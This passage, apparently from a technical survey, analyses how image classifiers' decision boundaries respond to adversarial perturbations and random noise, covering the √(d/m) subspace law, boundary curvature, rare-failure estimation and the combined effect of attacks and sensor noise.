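In some subspaces, no perturbation changes the label. For example, if x₁ must fall by as much as x₂ rises and x₃ is fixed, then s stays constant and the distance to a different label within that subspace is infinite.

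Fawzi and colleagues choose an m-dimensional subspace S at random and then look for the smallest perturbation in S that changes the label. They call this the semi-random regime because the subspace is random but the perturbation within it is worst-case. The literature on these distances writes d for the number of input values (n in the formulas above). When m = d, S contains every direction and the perturbation is fully adversarial. When m = 1, the perturbation is random noise, because the search is limited to a single line through x in a random direction and can only find how far along that line the label changes.

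### Why the distance grows by √(d/m)

For a two-class linear classifier, the relation between r_S and r follows from a projection. Let F(x) = w·x + b be the predicted class's score minus the other class's score.

1. A change δ alters F by w·δ. The most efficient δ points directly against w, so r = F(x)/‖w‖.
2. If δ must lie in S, split w into a part w_S inside S, called its projection, and a part at right angles to S. The second part contributes nothing to w·δ, so r_S = F(x)/‖w_S‖.
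3. Dividing one by the other gives r_S/r = ‖w‖/‖w_S‖.

It remains to find the length of the projection. Rotating everything together leaves lengths unchanged, so projecting a fixed w onto a random subspace is like projecting a random vector onto m fixed coordinates. The squares of a random unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and m of them average m/d in total. The projection therefore has a length of about √(m/d)·‖w‖, and

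r_S ≈ √(d/m) · r.

Fawzi and colleagues had already proved in 2015 that a linear classifier's tolerance of random noise exceeds r by a factor proportional to √d.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528. Suppose that its distance to the boundary is 0.3. The last column of this table gives the root-mean-square change per value, in steps of 1/255:

| Dimensions of S | Factor √(d/m) | Length needed | Change per value |
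|---|---|---|---|
| All 150,528 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 steps |
| 1,505 (1%) | 10 | 3 | 2 steps |
| 10 | 123 | 37 | 24 steps |
| 1 | 388 | 116 | 77 steps |

Random noise has to be very visible to change this label, but a perturbation from a random 1% of the dimensions can change it with only two brightness steps per value.

The formula is accurate when m is large. For two classes and m of at least 250, the 2016 theorem puts r_S between about 0.89 and 1.14 times √(d/m)·r with a probability of at least 90%. The distance along a single random direction is much less predictable because the direction's overlap with w varies widely. The overlap roughly follows a bell curve, so the distance is more than about 575 times r for half of all directions and less than about 200 times r for one in twenty. The factor of 388 gives the scale of this distance, but the value for an individual direction often differs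 from it by a factor of two or more.

### What happens when the boundary bends

The boundary of a deep network need not be flat. A perturbation in a random subspace travels a distance of about √(d/m)·r, mostly parallel to the boundary near x. If the boundary curves away from x like a ball of radius R, then moving a distance t parallel to it puts it about t²/(2R) farther away. For t = √(d/m)·r, this extra distance is about (d/m)·r²/(2R). It is small compared with r only if r/R is much smaller than 2m/d, so the boundary must be flatter when the subspace has fewer dimensions.

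Fawzi and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. To measure curvature, they take a point on the boundary between two classes and find the largest ball that touches the boundary there while staying inside one class's region. They do the same on the other side and keep the smaller radius. The smallest radius over the whole boundary is R, and the curvature is κ = 1/R. A flat boundary has κ = 0, and a spherical one of radius R has κ = 1/R. The theorem requires that

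κ · r ≤ 0.2 · m/(ζd),

where ζ is a correction that is close to 1 for large m. If the condition holds, bending can make r_S at most 12.5% smaller or 45% larger than the linear bounds allow. With more than two classes, the condition applies separately to the boundary between the predicted class and each class near enough to matter. Corners where three regions meet therefore do no harm.

This condition is strict. For the image with r = 0.3 and m at 1% of d, R must be at least 150. For a single random direction, R must exceed 225,000 even without the correction. The longest distance between any two images of this size is 388, so the boundary would have to be practically flat across the whole space of images. The theorem also assumes a smooth boundary, but ReLU networks have boundaries made of flat pieces that meet at creases. No ball fits on the inner side of a crease, so κ is infinite.

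The law can still hold when the condition fails. The toy network outputs B only when s is between 0.7 and 0.967, so B's region is a slab 0.154 thick. The largest ball that fits inside has a radius of 0.077, so κ · r is 1.5, far above the limit. The linear formula still gives the exact distance from the grey input in every subspace, because both faces of the slab are flat. κ is large because its definition takes the far face into account, even though that face never affects the nearest change of label.

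### Testing the law on trained networks

The theorem does not strictly cover ReLU networks, so the evidence that the law holds for them comes from measurements. Fawzi and colleagues tested LeNet, a small early convolutional network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet. For each network they took 1,000 images, drew a new random subspace for each image, and divided the measured r_S by the predicted value, √(d/m)·r. A ratio of 1 means the prediction was exact. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this ratio.

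| Network and data | m/d = 1/4 | m/d = 1/16 | m/d = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The averages are close to 1. The large spread for MNIST is mostly due to chance. One hundredth of its 784 dimensions is about eight, and eight random dimensions would give a standard deviation of about 0.33 even for a linear classifier with two classes.

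The averages go no lower than m/d = 1/100, so they don't test the √d law for a single random direction. An average would be a poor test there anyway, because for a linear classifier it is infinite, since some random directions run almost parallel to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues instead show one photograph of a cauliflower that VGG-F labels as an artichoke after each of three perturbations. The random noise is plainly visible, while the perturbation from ten random dimensions is much less visible.

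κ is difficult to estimate in so many dimensions, so they instead drew two-dimensional slices through the input space, each containing the worst-case direction and one random direction. The boundaries in these slices were nearly flat except at corners between classes, and the curvature of the plotted lines satisfied the theorem's condition for m as low as 0.1% of d. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) includes a similar slice, in which an error found with random noise and an error found with PGD lie in the same connected region, and the region's edge looks almost straight. But a slice shows bending in only two dimensions, while κ depends on the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary.

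### Later tests and the choice of norm

The law has since held on a newer network with a stronger attack. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) restricted PGD to random subspaces of dimension m. They tested a ResNet50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network on MNIST. For each m, they plotted the attack's success rate against the permitted ℓ₂ perturbation size ε. The curves differed widely, but plotting success against ε·√(m/d) made them almost identical.

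With the ℓ∞ norm, ε must grow by a factor of d/m rather than its square root, because changing each of m pixels by ε, as FGSM does, moves a weighted sum by an amount that is on average proportional to m. In the toy network, changing all three pixels requires 0.067 per pixel, while changing only x₁ requires three times as much, 0.2. An attacker who controls a random 1% of an image's values therefore needs about 10 times the ℓ₂ size but 100 times the ℓ∞ size. Godfrey and colleagues also found this scaling in their ℓ∞ experiments. Success rates fell substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions.

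The law applies only to subspaces chosen at random. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, trained a network on artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which distinguished the classes. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along that dimension, 27.9 in a random three-dimensional subspace, and 102 in one at right angles to the useful dimension. The law predicts about 14 for a typical three-dimensional subspace, although a single draw can easily be off by a factor of two.

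Photographs produce similar differences. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured distances within bands of spatial frequency, where low frequencies are broad patches of light and dark and high frequencies are fine detail. In networks for MNIST and ImageNet, boundaries were much closer at low frequencies than at high ones. To check whether this came from the networks' design, the researchers swapped the high and low frequencies in the training images and trained again. The distances largely swapped too, so the data must have caused most of the pattern. √(d/m) can therefore be badly wrong for noise with a particular texture.

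### Measured curvature and adversarial training

Ten years after the original slices, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the curvature directly. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one at right angles to that direction, and so on, until they had 50 directions. The following counts for ResNet-50, calculated from their accuracy figures, show how many of the 100 labels change at a given ℓ₂ distance:

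| Distance | Ordinary, nearest direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, nearest | Adversarially trained, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |

Adversarial training raises the median distance in the nearest direction from just over 0.1 to between 0.5 and 1. The search can miss a nearer boundary, so the true distances may be smaller.

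Paiton and colleagues found 50 directions for every image, which also suggests that the ordinary network's boundary bends near these images. For a linear classifier with ten classes, ignoring the limits on pixel values, an exact search of this kind would end after at most nine directions. Each step would find the shortest route to one of the other nine classes, and later changes could not reach that class because they must be at right angles to all the routes found so far.

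Paiton and colleagues also calculated how sharply the decision boundary bends. Each point on the boundary has a set of perpendicular directions along the surface, each with its own principal curvature. These curvatures depend on the second derivatives of F divided by the length of F's gradient, where F is the difference between the two classes' scores. They point out that earlier papers used inconsistent formulas. One formula left out the division, so multiplying every score by 10 would have multiplied the calculated curvature by 10 without moving the boundary. Because ReLU has no useful second derivatives, they trained the networks with a smooth alternative.

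At every point examined, the boundary curved towards the input in some directions and away from it in others. Near the images, the boundaries of ordinary networks tended to curve away from the input on average. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter. Curvature was much greater within the first ten directions from the search than within random subspaces, where ordinary and adversarial training differed less. This helps explain why the √(d/m) law works so well for networks whose boundaries are not flat, since a random subspace mostly misses the directions in which the boundary bends sharply. The slices from 2016, which each paired the worst-case direction with a random one, mostly missed them too.

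The curvature measurements for ResNet-50 cover 50 images, with ten directions for each. Those for WideResNet-70 cover only ten images, with similar results. Paiton and colleagues did not test the √(d/m) law itself, so we can only infer that it is accurate for adversarially trained networks from the flatter boundaries of those networks.

How close the boundary is may be related to how wide a range of images a network assigns to each class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. These images varied along about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of the class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions tended to be more accurate under attack.

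Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions passes close to every image. In their simplified model, where the region is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the number of dimensions rises to 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but Paiton and colleagues found a different label within 0.25 of nearly every image, so the number of dimensions alone cannot explain why the boundaries are so close.

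### Transformers

Transformers, which process an image as a set of patches that exchange information, have replaced convolutional networks in many uses. Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information*, measured average ℓ∞ distances for two networks of each type, in steps of 1/255:

| Network | Type | Arbitrary directions | Gradient direction |
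|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3 | Convolutional | 66.4 | 26.3 |
| Inc-v4 | Convolutional | 68.5 | 33.8 |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 83.3 | 26.4 |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 81.7 | 23.8 |

The transformers' boundaries were farther away in arbitrary directions, but no farther in the gradient direction. The ratios between the columns, from 2.0 to 3.4, are far below √d, but they are not a fair test of the law because the distances use a different norm and the gradient at the original image may not point to the nearest boundary.

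The distance to the boundary along a single gradient direction can be especially misleading for a transformer. Kim, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers*, moved ImageNet photographs in a straight line along the FGSM direction and recorded the activations just before the final scores. In two convolutional networks the activations moved in nearly straight lines. In two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, they often followed a curve at first, and the boundary seemed farther away than in the convolutional networks. When Kim and colleagues gave Swin-T's images a small random shift and recalculated the gradient direction, the boundary was usually much closer in the new direction.

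They describe a curve in the activations, so their result does not measure the boundary's curvature. Neither group varied the number of dimensions available to the attacker, so the √(d/m) law remains untested on these transformers.

### Mostly random, but still small

For a linear classifier, the smallest label-changing perturbation in S has length √(d/m)·r, but its component along the worst-case direction has length r. That component accounts for only m/d of the perturbation's squared length. When m is 1% of d, the other 99% of the squared length has no effect on the difference in scores, yet the whole perturbation is only ten times as long as the worst-case one. For an image as close to the boundary as those in these experiments, a perturbation of that length can still be too small to see.

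Fawzi and colleagues demonstrate this with a subspace built from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. It has one dimension for every 228 input values, so the law predicts a perturbation about 15 times as long as the worst-case one. Although the subspace is not truly random, the network labels the altered photograph a pineapple, and the photograph looks the same as the original.

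Taking most directions away from an attacker is therefore a weak defence under the ℓ₂ norm. Restricting the attacker to a random 1% of the dimensions makes the necessary perturbation ten times as long, only slightly more than the increase from adversarial training for ResNet-50. A perturbation in a single random direction must be 388 times as long as the worst-case one, but this margin protects only against noise that nobody has optimised. The networks in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) withstand large random perturbations but still fail under small adversarial ones.

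## What tests with random noise can and cannot establish

A test with random noise measures how often the label changes, while an attacker needs only one perturbation that changes it.

### Two definitions of stability

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues define both properties in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. Let f(x) be the predicted label.

- f is ε-stable at x if f(x + s) = f(x) for every perturbation s with an ℓ₂ norm of at most ε.
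- f is ε-stable at x with confidence υ if f(x + s) = f(x) with probability at least υ, when s comes from a given distribution μ of perturbations with norm at most ε.

The second property is probabilistic stability. The first property implies it for any μ, with υ = 1, but the converse is false. In the toy network, for example, one of the eight equally likely ±0.1 perturbations of the grey input changes the label. Each perturbation has norm 0.173, so the network is 0.173-stable at that input with confidence 87.5%, but it is not 0.173-stable in the first sense.

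A value of υ means little without μ. If all three pixels move up or down together by 0.1, the norm is still 0.173, but the label never changes and the confidence rises to 100%.

### A boundary that noise almost never crosses

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose the decision boundary near one image is flat and 0.1 away, and a tester adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.018 to every value. The noise has a norm of 0.018 × √3,072 ≈ 1, ten times the norm an attacker needs to cross the boundary.

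1. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can take the image across it.
2. This component is also Gaussian, with the same standard deviation of 0.018.
3. To cross the boundary it must exceed 0.1, which is 5.54 standard deviations. The probability is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 67 million.

For noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the image, Sutton and colleagues prove that the probability of crossing a flat boundary at distance ε is at most

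½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

With ε = 0.1, δ = 1 and n = 3,072, this limit is 9.9 × 10⁻⁸. For an image with 150,528 values, it is about 10⁻³²⁹.

The limit shrinks exponentially with n only if δ/ε stays fixed. If the noise instead has a fixed standard deviation per pixel, its norm grows with √n, and the probability of crossing a boundary at distance 0.1 does not depend on the number of pixels. The probability also rises quickly with the noise norm. In the CIFAR-10 example, doubling the norm to 2 raises it to 0.28%, and a norm of 5 raises it to 13%. This fits the √d law, under which typical noise must be about 55 times as long as the worst-case perturbation to cross the boundary.

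### What a clean run of 10,000 draws proves

If the label changes with probability q on each draw of noise, the chance of seeing no change in N independent draws is (1 − q)^N. Seeing no change rules out, at 95% confidence, any q for which this chance is below 5%, which leaves an upper limit of about 3/N. If the label never changes in 10,000 draws, q is below about 0.03% at the same confidence level.

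The network in the example would pass this test 99.985% of the time. A network whose label never changes would always pass, so a pass cannot distinguish between the two. Lowering the limit to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ would take about 200 million draws without a failure.

Even then, the limit applies to the share of perturbations that change the label, not to the size of the smallest one. The failures could form a thin spike whose tip is arbitrarily close to the image. If the tester knew that the boundary was flat, 10,000 draws at norm 1 without a failure would place it at least 0.062 away, since a nearer boundary would cause failures in more than 0.03% of draws. But the draws do not test whether the boundary is flat. Randomized smoothing, covered in the next section, does not need this assumption because it replaces the classifier with a vote over noisy copies of the input.

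The limit also depends on what the tester samples. Testing 10,000 noise patterns on one image gives a limit on the failure rate for that image alone. Testing one pattern on each of 10,000 images gives a limit on the average failure rate across images, so one image in 3,400 could still fail under every pattern.

### Estimating very small failure rates

When failures are this rare, almost no draws from plain sampling produce one. Importance sampling draws noise from a distribution that causes more failures, then corrects for the change. In the example, the tester can add the adversarial perturbation of norm 0.1 to every noise pattern, so that about half the draws cross the boundary. Each failure is then weighted by the shifted pattern's probability density under the original noise distribution divided by its density under the shifted one. The sum of the failures' weights divided by the total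 number of draws estimates the original failure probability. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is about 2.5% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about 10¹¹ draws to be as precise.

Multilevel splitting does not require a known adversarial perturbation. The tester sets a series of decreasing margins, ending at zero, and

1. draws noise patterns and keeps those that push the margin below the first level,
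2. copies the survivors and moves the copies by small random steps that preserve the original noise distribution, rejecting any step that takes the margin back above the level,
3. records the share that falls below the next level, and repeats.

The failure probability is the product of these shares. For example, seven shares of 0.1 and one of 0.15 give 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. A few thousand draws at each of the eight levels can estimate this probability, instead of hundreds of millions of draws.

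Both methods can miss an isolated pocket of errors, which makes the estimate too low. Noise shifted towards one part of the boundary seldom reaches another part, and splitting works poorly if the margin stays high until just before the label changes.

### Why most inputs could be this vulnerable

The image in the example is close to a flat boundary. Sutton and colleagues describe a model in which almost every input is also close to such a boundary, even though the classifier is accurate.

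1. The inputs of each class lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the centres of the two balls are 2ε apart. The probability density of each class is nowhere more than A times that of a uniform distribution over its ball.
2. The classifier's boundary is the plane halfway between the centres.
3. In many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is close to any given plane through its centre. Most inputs are therefore about as far from the boundary as the centre of their ball, which is ε away.
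4. Few inputs are on the wrong side, so the error rate is at most ½A(1 − ε²)^(n/2).
5. Few inputs are much farther away than ε, so the share that withstands every perturbation of norm δ is at most ½A(1 − (δ − ε)²)^(n/2).
6. Random noise has only a small component towards the boundary. The chance that an input is misclassified after noise from a ball of radius δ is at most A(1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2).

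For ε = 0.05 and A = 1, these formulas give the following upper limits:

| Quantity | n = 3,072 | n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs misclassified without a perturbation | 1.1% | 10⁻⁸² |
| Inputs that withstand every perturbation of norm 0.1 | 1.1% | 10⁻⁸² |
| Chance of an error after noise of norm up to 1 | 38% | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |

In this model, the gradient of the loss points directly toward the boundary, so a gradient attack finds the best direction immediately. A perturbation that pushes one input well past the boundary also pushes most other inputs of the same class across it, which may explain why a single perturbation can fool a network on many images.

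The first premise fits photographs poorly. Salvatore and colleagues found that photographs of one class vary along very few dimensions, and such data would need an enormous A. Sutton and colleagues also prove a version for any data distribution and for curved boundaries, but its limits depend on how far the boundary deviates from a plane and how the data are distributed around it. The formula for a single image near a flat boundary requires no assumption about the data.

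They also found an exception, in which each class fills half a ball and the two flat faces touch, leaving no gap between the classes. Noise of norm 1 then changes about a quarter of the labels, whatever the number of dimensions n. This is because the typical distance to the boundary and the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Since they have the same spread, the noise component is larger than the distance half the time, and it points towards the boundary in half of those cases. With a fixed gap, the noise component shrinks as n grows but the distance does not, so noise tests stop finding the errors.

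### Measured failures under noise

To test the theory, Sutton and colleagues trained a separate convolutional network for each pair of classes they studied in CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and a set of German traffic signs. They also took two existing ImageNet networks. For each image, they moved along the gradient of the loss in up to 256 steps, up to a maximum ℓ₂ norm of 5, and recorded the shortest change that altered the label. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of that length.

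The first row below gives the share of correctly classified test images whose classification the attack changed. The other rows give the share of those images for which at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations caused an error. Figures for the first three data sets are medians over several pairs of classes.

| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
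|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | 90.0% | 53.0% | 77.0% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Noise, 2 times as long | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | almost none | almost none |
| Noise, 5 times as long | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% | almost none | almost none |
| Noise, 10 times as long | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

These shares are much higher than the probability of failure on a single draw. In one CIFAR-10 network, noise with ten times the norm of the attack caused errors in 83 of 2,000 draws for a picture of a cat and only 4 of 2,000 for a picture of an aeroplane, but both images count as failures. The noise added to the cat picture had a norm of 19.4 and changed some pixel values by more than the whole range from black to white.

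Noise is far less effective than an attack, but more effective than the flat-boundary formula predicts. For CIFAR-10 and noise ten times as long as the attack, the formula gives a failure probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per draw, as in the earlier example. At that rate, only about 0.003% of images should fail at least once in 2,000 draws, but 40.6% did. This is probably because the recorded attack length overestimates the distance to the boundary, since the search followed only one direction. If the true distance were 60% of the recorded one, the formula would predict at least one failure for 59% of images. Bends in the boundary may also contribute.

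The researchers then added noise to the CIFAR-10 images during training, drawing each change evenly from the range −a to a. Averaging their test results over nine pairs of classes gives:

| a | Accuracy | Attack succeeds | Mean ℓ₂ norm of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 88.6% | 93.2% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 90.2% | 1.01 |

The strongest noise lowered accuracy by nine points and left the attack's success rate almost unchanged. The slight rise in the average norm may not be a real gain, because images close to the boundary are the easiest to attack, and they are left out of the average if the less accurate network already misclassifies them.

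### Averages over a ball

Some researchers measure the average change in the scores instead of counting changed labels. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, define "perturbation stability" as

𝒫(f, ε) = the average of ‖J(x)(x̂ − x)‖₂,

where J(x) is the Jacobian at the image x and x̂ is a random point in the ball of radius ε around x. The average also runs over images and over the random weights with which training starts. Despite the name, a larger value means a less stable network.

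For a network with one output and a gradient of length g, the average response is about 0.8gε/√d, while the largest is gε. With d = 3,072, the average is 69 times smaller than the largest. Both are proportional to g, so on a single image they rank networks in the same order. The difference from a Lipschitz constant comes from averaging over images. If the gradient has length 1 on 999 images and length 100 on one more, the average length is 1.1 but the Lipschitz constant is at least 100. Zhu and colleagues prefer the average because a worst-case measure does not describe how the network behaves on the whole data set.

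For networks whose weights change little during training, the upper bound on 𝒫 first rises and then falls towards a constant as the layers become wider. The effect of depth depends on the size of the initial random weights. Under LeCun initialization, where each weight has a variance of 1/m for layers of m neurons, the bound contains a factor of (1/√2)^(L−2) for L layers, which is 1/16 for ten layers. Under He initialization, which doubles the variance, this factor disappears and the bound grows with depth. Experiments on MNIST with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384 showed the same trends.

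Like a Lipschitz constant, 𝒫 does not account for the margin. With LeCun initialization, each ReLU layer also halves the average squared size of the signal, so the scores may shrink along with their response to noise. 𝒫 also uses only the slope at the original image, so in the toy network it would not detect the steep region, even for a ball large enough to reach it.

### Robustness curves

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use a measure that needs only the network's outputs. They add Gaussian noise to each numerical input, with a standard deviation σ times that input's own, and calculate the mean squared error over the data set. They repeat this many times and find θ, the smallest value that the error stays below in at least 95% of repetitions. A robustness curve plots θ, divided by the error without noise, against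 σ.

They tested five small networks. Two predict a single number: US cancer mortality from the calendar year, and flu vaccination rates from a country's position in a list. The other three classify heart disease, breast cancer and MNIST digits, and for these the error is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Levene and Harris fitted an S-shaped curve to each set of results and calculated an index from 0 to 1, where higher means more robust. With noise on every numerical input, the results were:

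| Data set | σ at which θ is twice the clean error | Upper limit of fitted curve, relative to clean error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 0.055 | 242 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination | 0.073 | 93 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | 0.303 | 10.1 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | above 1 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| MNIST | 0.153 | 31 | 0.17 |

The index ranks the cancer-deaths network as the most robust, although its error doubles at a lower noise level than any other network's. That level, σ = 0.055, shifts the calendar year by only about six months. The heart-disease network ranks fourth, even though its error has not quite doubled at σ = 1. These rankings arise because the index first rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1. It therefore measures how early each curve rises towards its own upper limit, regardless of how large the error becomes. The first column is more informative for a user who cares about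 the size of the error.

Dividing by the clean error can mislead as well. The clean error is 0.014 for MNIST and 0.106 for heart disease, so double the MNIST error is still only about a quarter of the heart-disease error without noise. The cancer and flu results also rest on only 31 data points each, and Levene and Harris tested those networks on their training data.

### A theorem about unstable training

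None of these tests explains why training produces networks with such close boundaries. In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) prove that for some tasks training unavoidably produces such networks if their size is fixed in advance, even though a stable and accurate network of another size exists.

Inputs have d ≥ 2 values between 0 and 1, and the label is 0 or 1. The theorem states that there are infinitely many labelling rules, and for every ε > 0 infinitely many data distributions, with the following property. Choose any ReLU network size, with hidden layers of N₁, …, N_{L−1} neurons, any whole number q ≥ 1 and any probability p between 0 and 1. Let the total number of training and validation examples be at least

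C · max{ p⁻³, q^(3/2) · [(N₁ + 1) × … × (N_{L−1} + 1)]^(3/2) },

where C is a constant. Then, with probability above 1 − p, all of the following are true:

1. Some network of the chosen size labels every training and validation example correctly, and has the lowest possible training loss.
2. For every network of that size, at least q of the examples become wrong after a perturbation smaller than ε. The same perturbation works on all q of them and changes at most two input values.
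3. A network of a different size labels every example correctly, along with all inputs within a certain small distance of an example.

The proof uses a task in which the correct label depends only on the first input value, but the second value gives it away. In one version, the label is 1 if 1/x₁, rounded up, is odd:

| Example | x₁ | x₂ | 1/x₁, rounded up | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
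| 2 | 0.400 | δ | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.222 | δ | 5 | 1 |

A network that calculates x₂/δ labels every example correctly, but subtracting the tiny amount δ from x₂ in example 2 changes its output to 0, while the correct label is still 1. A stable network must use x₁ instead, and the label keeps alternating as x₁ approaches zero. The output of a ReLU network of fixed size has a limited number of straight pieces along the x₁ axis, so it cannot match every alternation once there are enough examples.

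Bastounis and colleagues conclude that adversarial training cannot solve the problem when network size is fixed, because it still searches among networks of that size, and that more training data can make the problem worse. The theorem supports both conclusions for these tasks, but its assumptions limit how far they apply to ordinary networks.

The conditions in the proof make C about 4 million, so for a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, the theorem requires about 4 × 10¹⁵ examples to guarantee that even one is unstable (q = 1). Instability could occur with far fewer examples, but the theorem does not establish that. Because q grows more slowly than the data set, the guaranteed share of unstable examples shrinks as the data set grows.

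The theorem also applies only if the size of the network stays fixed as the data grow, but engineers do use larger networks for larger data sets. The theorem does not rule out a stable network in that case, although training might still produce a network that uses the easier rule based on x₂.

The stable network in the third statement is not very stable either. Its guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is (Cn)⁻⁴, where n is the larger of the two example counts divided by p. With the constant from the proof, the radius is always below 10⁻⁵⁰, far less than one step of brightness in an image. The network does withstand the attack on x₂, because it ignores x₂.

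Finally, the data are artificial. Sutton and colleagues, who include Bastounis, distinguish their own model, which is meant to describe typical tasks, from results showing that unstable tasks exist. Noise tests can also detect the instability in the artificial task. If the network rounds x₂/δ to the nearer label, Gaussian noise with standard deviation δ on x₂ changes its answer on 31% of draws, whatever the number of dimensions.

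### When the disturbances really are random

When there is no attacker, the failure probability is the quantity an engineer needs. Suppose a camera takes 30 pictures a second, every picture is 0.1 from a flat boundary, and the sensor adds fresh Gaussian noise of norm 1 each time. At a failure rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per picture, the network mislabels about one picture every 26 days. Yet it would fail a requirement that no perturbation of norm 1 may change the label.

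Meeting that requirement could increase the number of errors. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison was about six percentage points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model. For a camera exposed only to weak random noise, that loss in accuracy would cause far more errors than the added robustness would prevent.

This defence of noise tests holds only if the test noise resembles the noise in use. If dim light doubles the noise norm to 2, the same camera makes about 7,200 errors a day. The directions of the noise matter as much as its size. Suppose the noise still has norm 1 but varies along only 300 dimensions, as broad patches of light and shade might, including the direction straight towards the boundary. Its standard deviation in that direction is then 1/√300 = 0.058 instead of 0.018, and the failure rate rises from 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ to about 4%.

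## An adversarial perturbation and random noise in the same input

The camera in the last example faced no attacker. Suppose now that someone puts a sticker with an adversarial pattern on a road sign. The camera photographs the altered sign and adds its own sensor noise, so the network receives the combined perturbation

x + δ + η,

where x is the clean image, δ is the adversarial perturbation and η is the random noise. A tester who applies δ and η separately can miss errors that occur only when both are present.

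### A linear example

Suppose a two-class linear classifier has the score difference F(x) = w·x + b, where w has length 1. One image has a margin of 1. An attacker can add a perturbation with an ℓ₂ norm of up to 0.5, and the camera adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.25 to each pixel.

1. The attacker's best choice is δ = −0.5w, which lowers the margin from 1 to 0.5. Without noise, the label never changes.
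2. Noise alone changes F by w·η, which is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.25 because w has length 1. To change the label, it must be below −1, which is four standard deviations. The probability is about 0.003%.
3. After the attack, the noise only has to remove the remaining 0.5, which is two standard deviations. The probability is about 2.3%.

The label therefore changes about 700 times as often under the combined perturbation as under noise alone. Separate tests would probably miss this, because the attack test would find no error and a noise test with 10,000 draws would find none 73% of the time.

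An attack of norm a changes this label with probability Φ((a − 1)/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.

| Norm of attack | Without noise | With noise, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never changes the label | 0.003% |
| 0.25 | never | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | never | 2.3% |
| 0.75 | never | 16% |
| 1.1 | always | 66% |
| 1.25 | always | 84% |

Random noise helps the attacker when the adversarial perturbation is too weak to reach the decision boundary. If the perturbation is strong enough to cross it, noise sometimes moves the image back across and restores the correct label.

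### Whether the attacker sees the noise

An attacker who puts a sticker on a sign must choose δ before the camera adds its noise. The same is true if the noise arises later, in an analog chip that runs the network. But an attacker who alters a stored photograph can see the noise first. The two attackers' best success rates are

- choosing first: the maximum over δ of P(the label of x + δ + η is wrong),
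- choosing after seeing η: P(some allowed δ makes the label of x + δ + η wrong).

The second is never lower than the first, because an attacker who sees the noise can always ignore it. In the linear example the two are equal, because −0.5w is the best choice no matter what the noise is.

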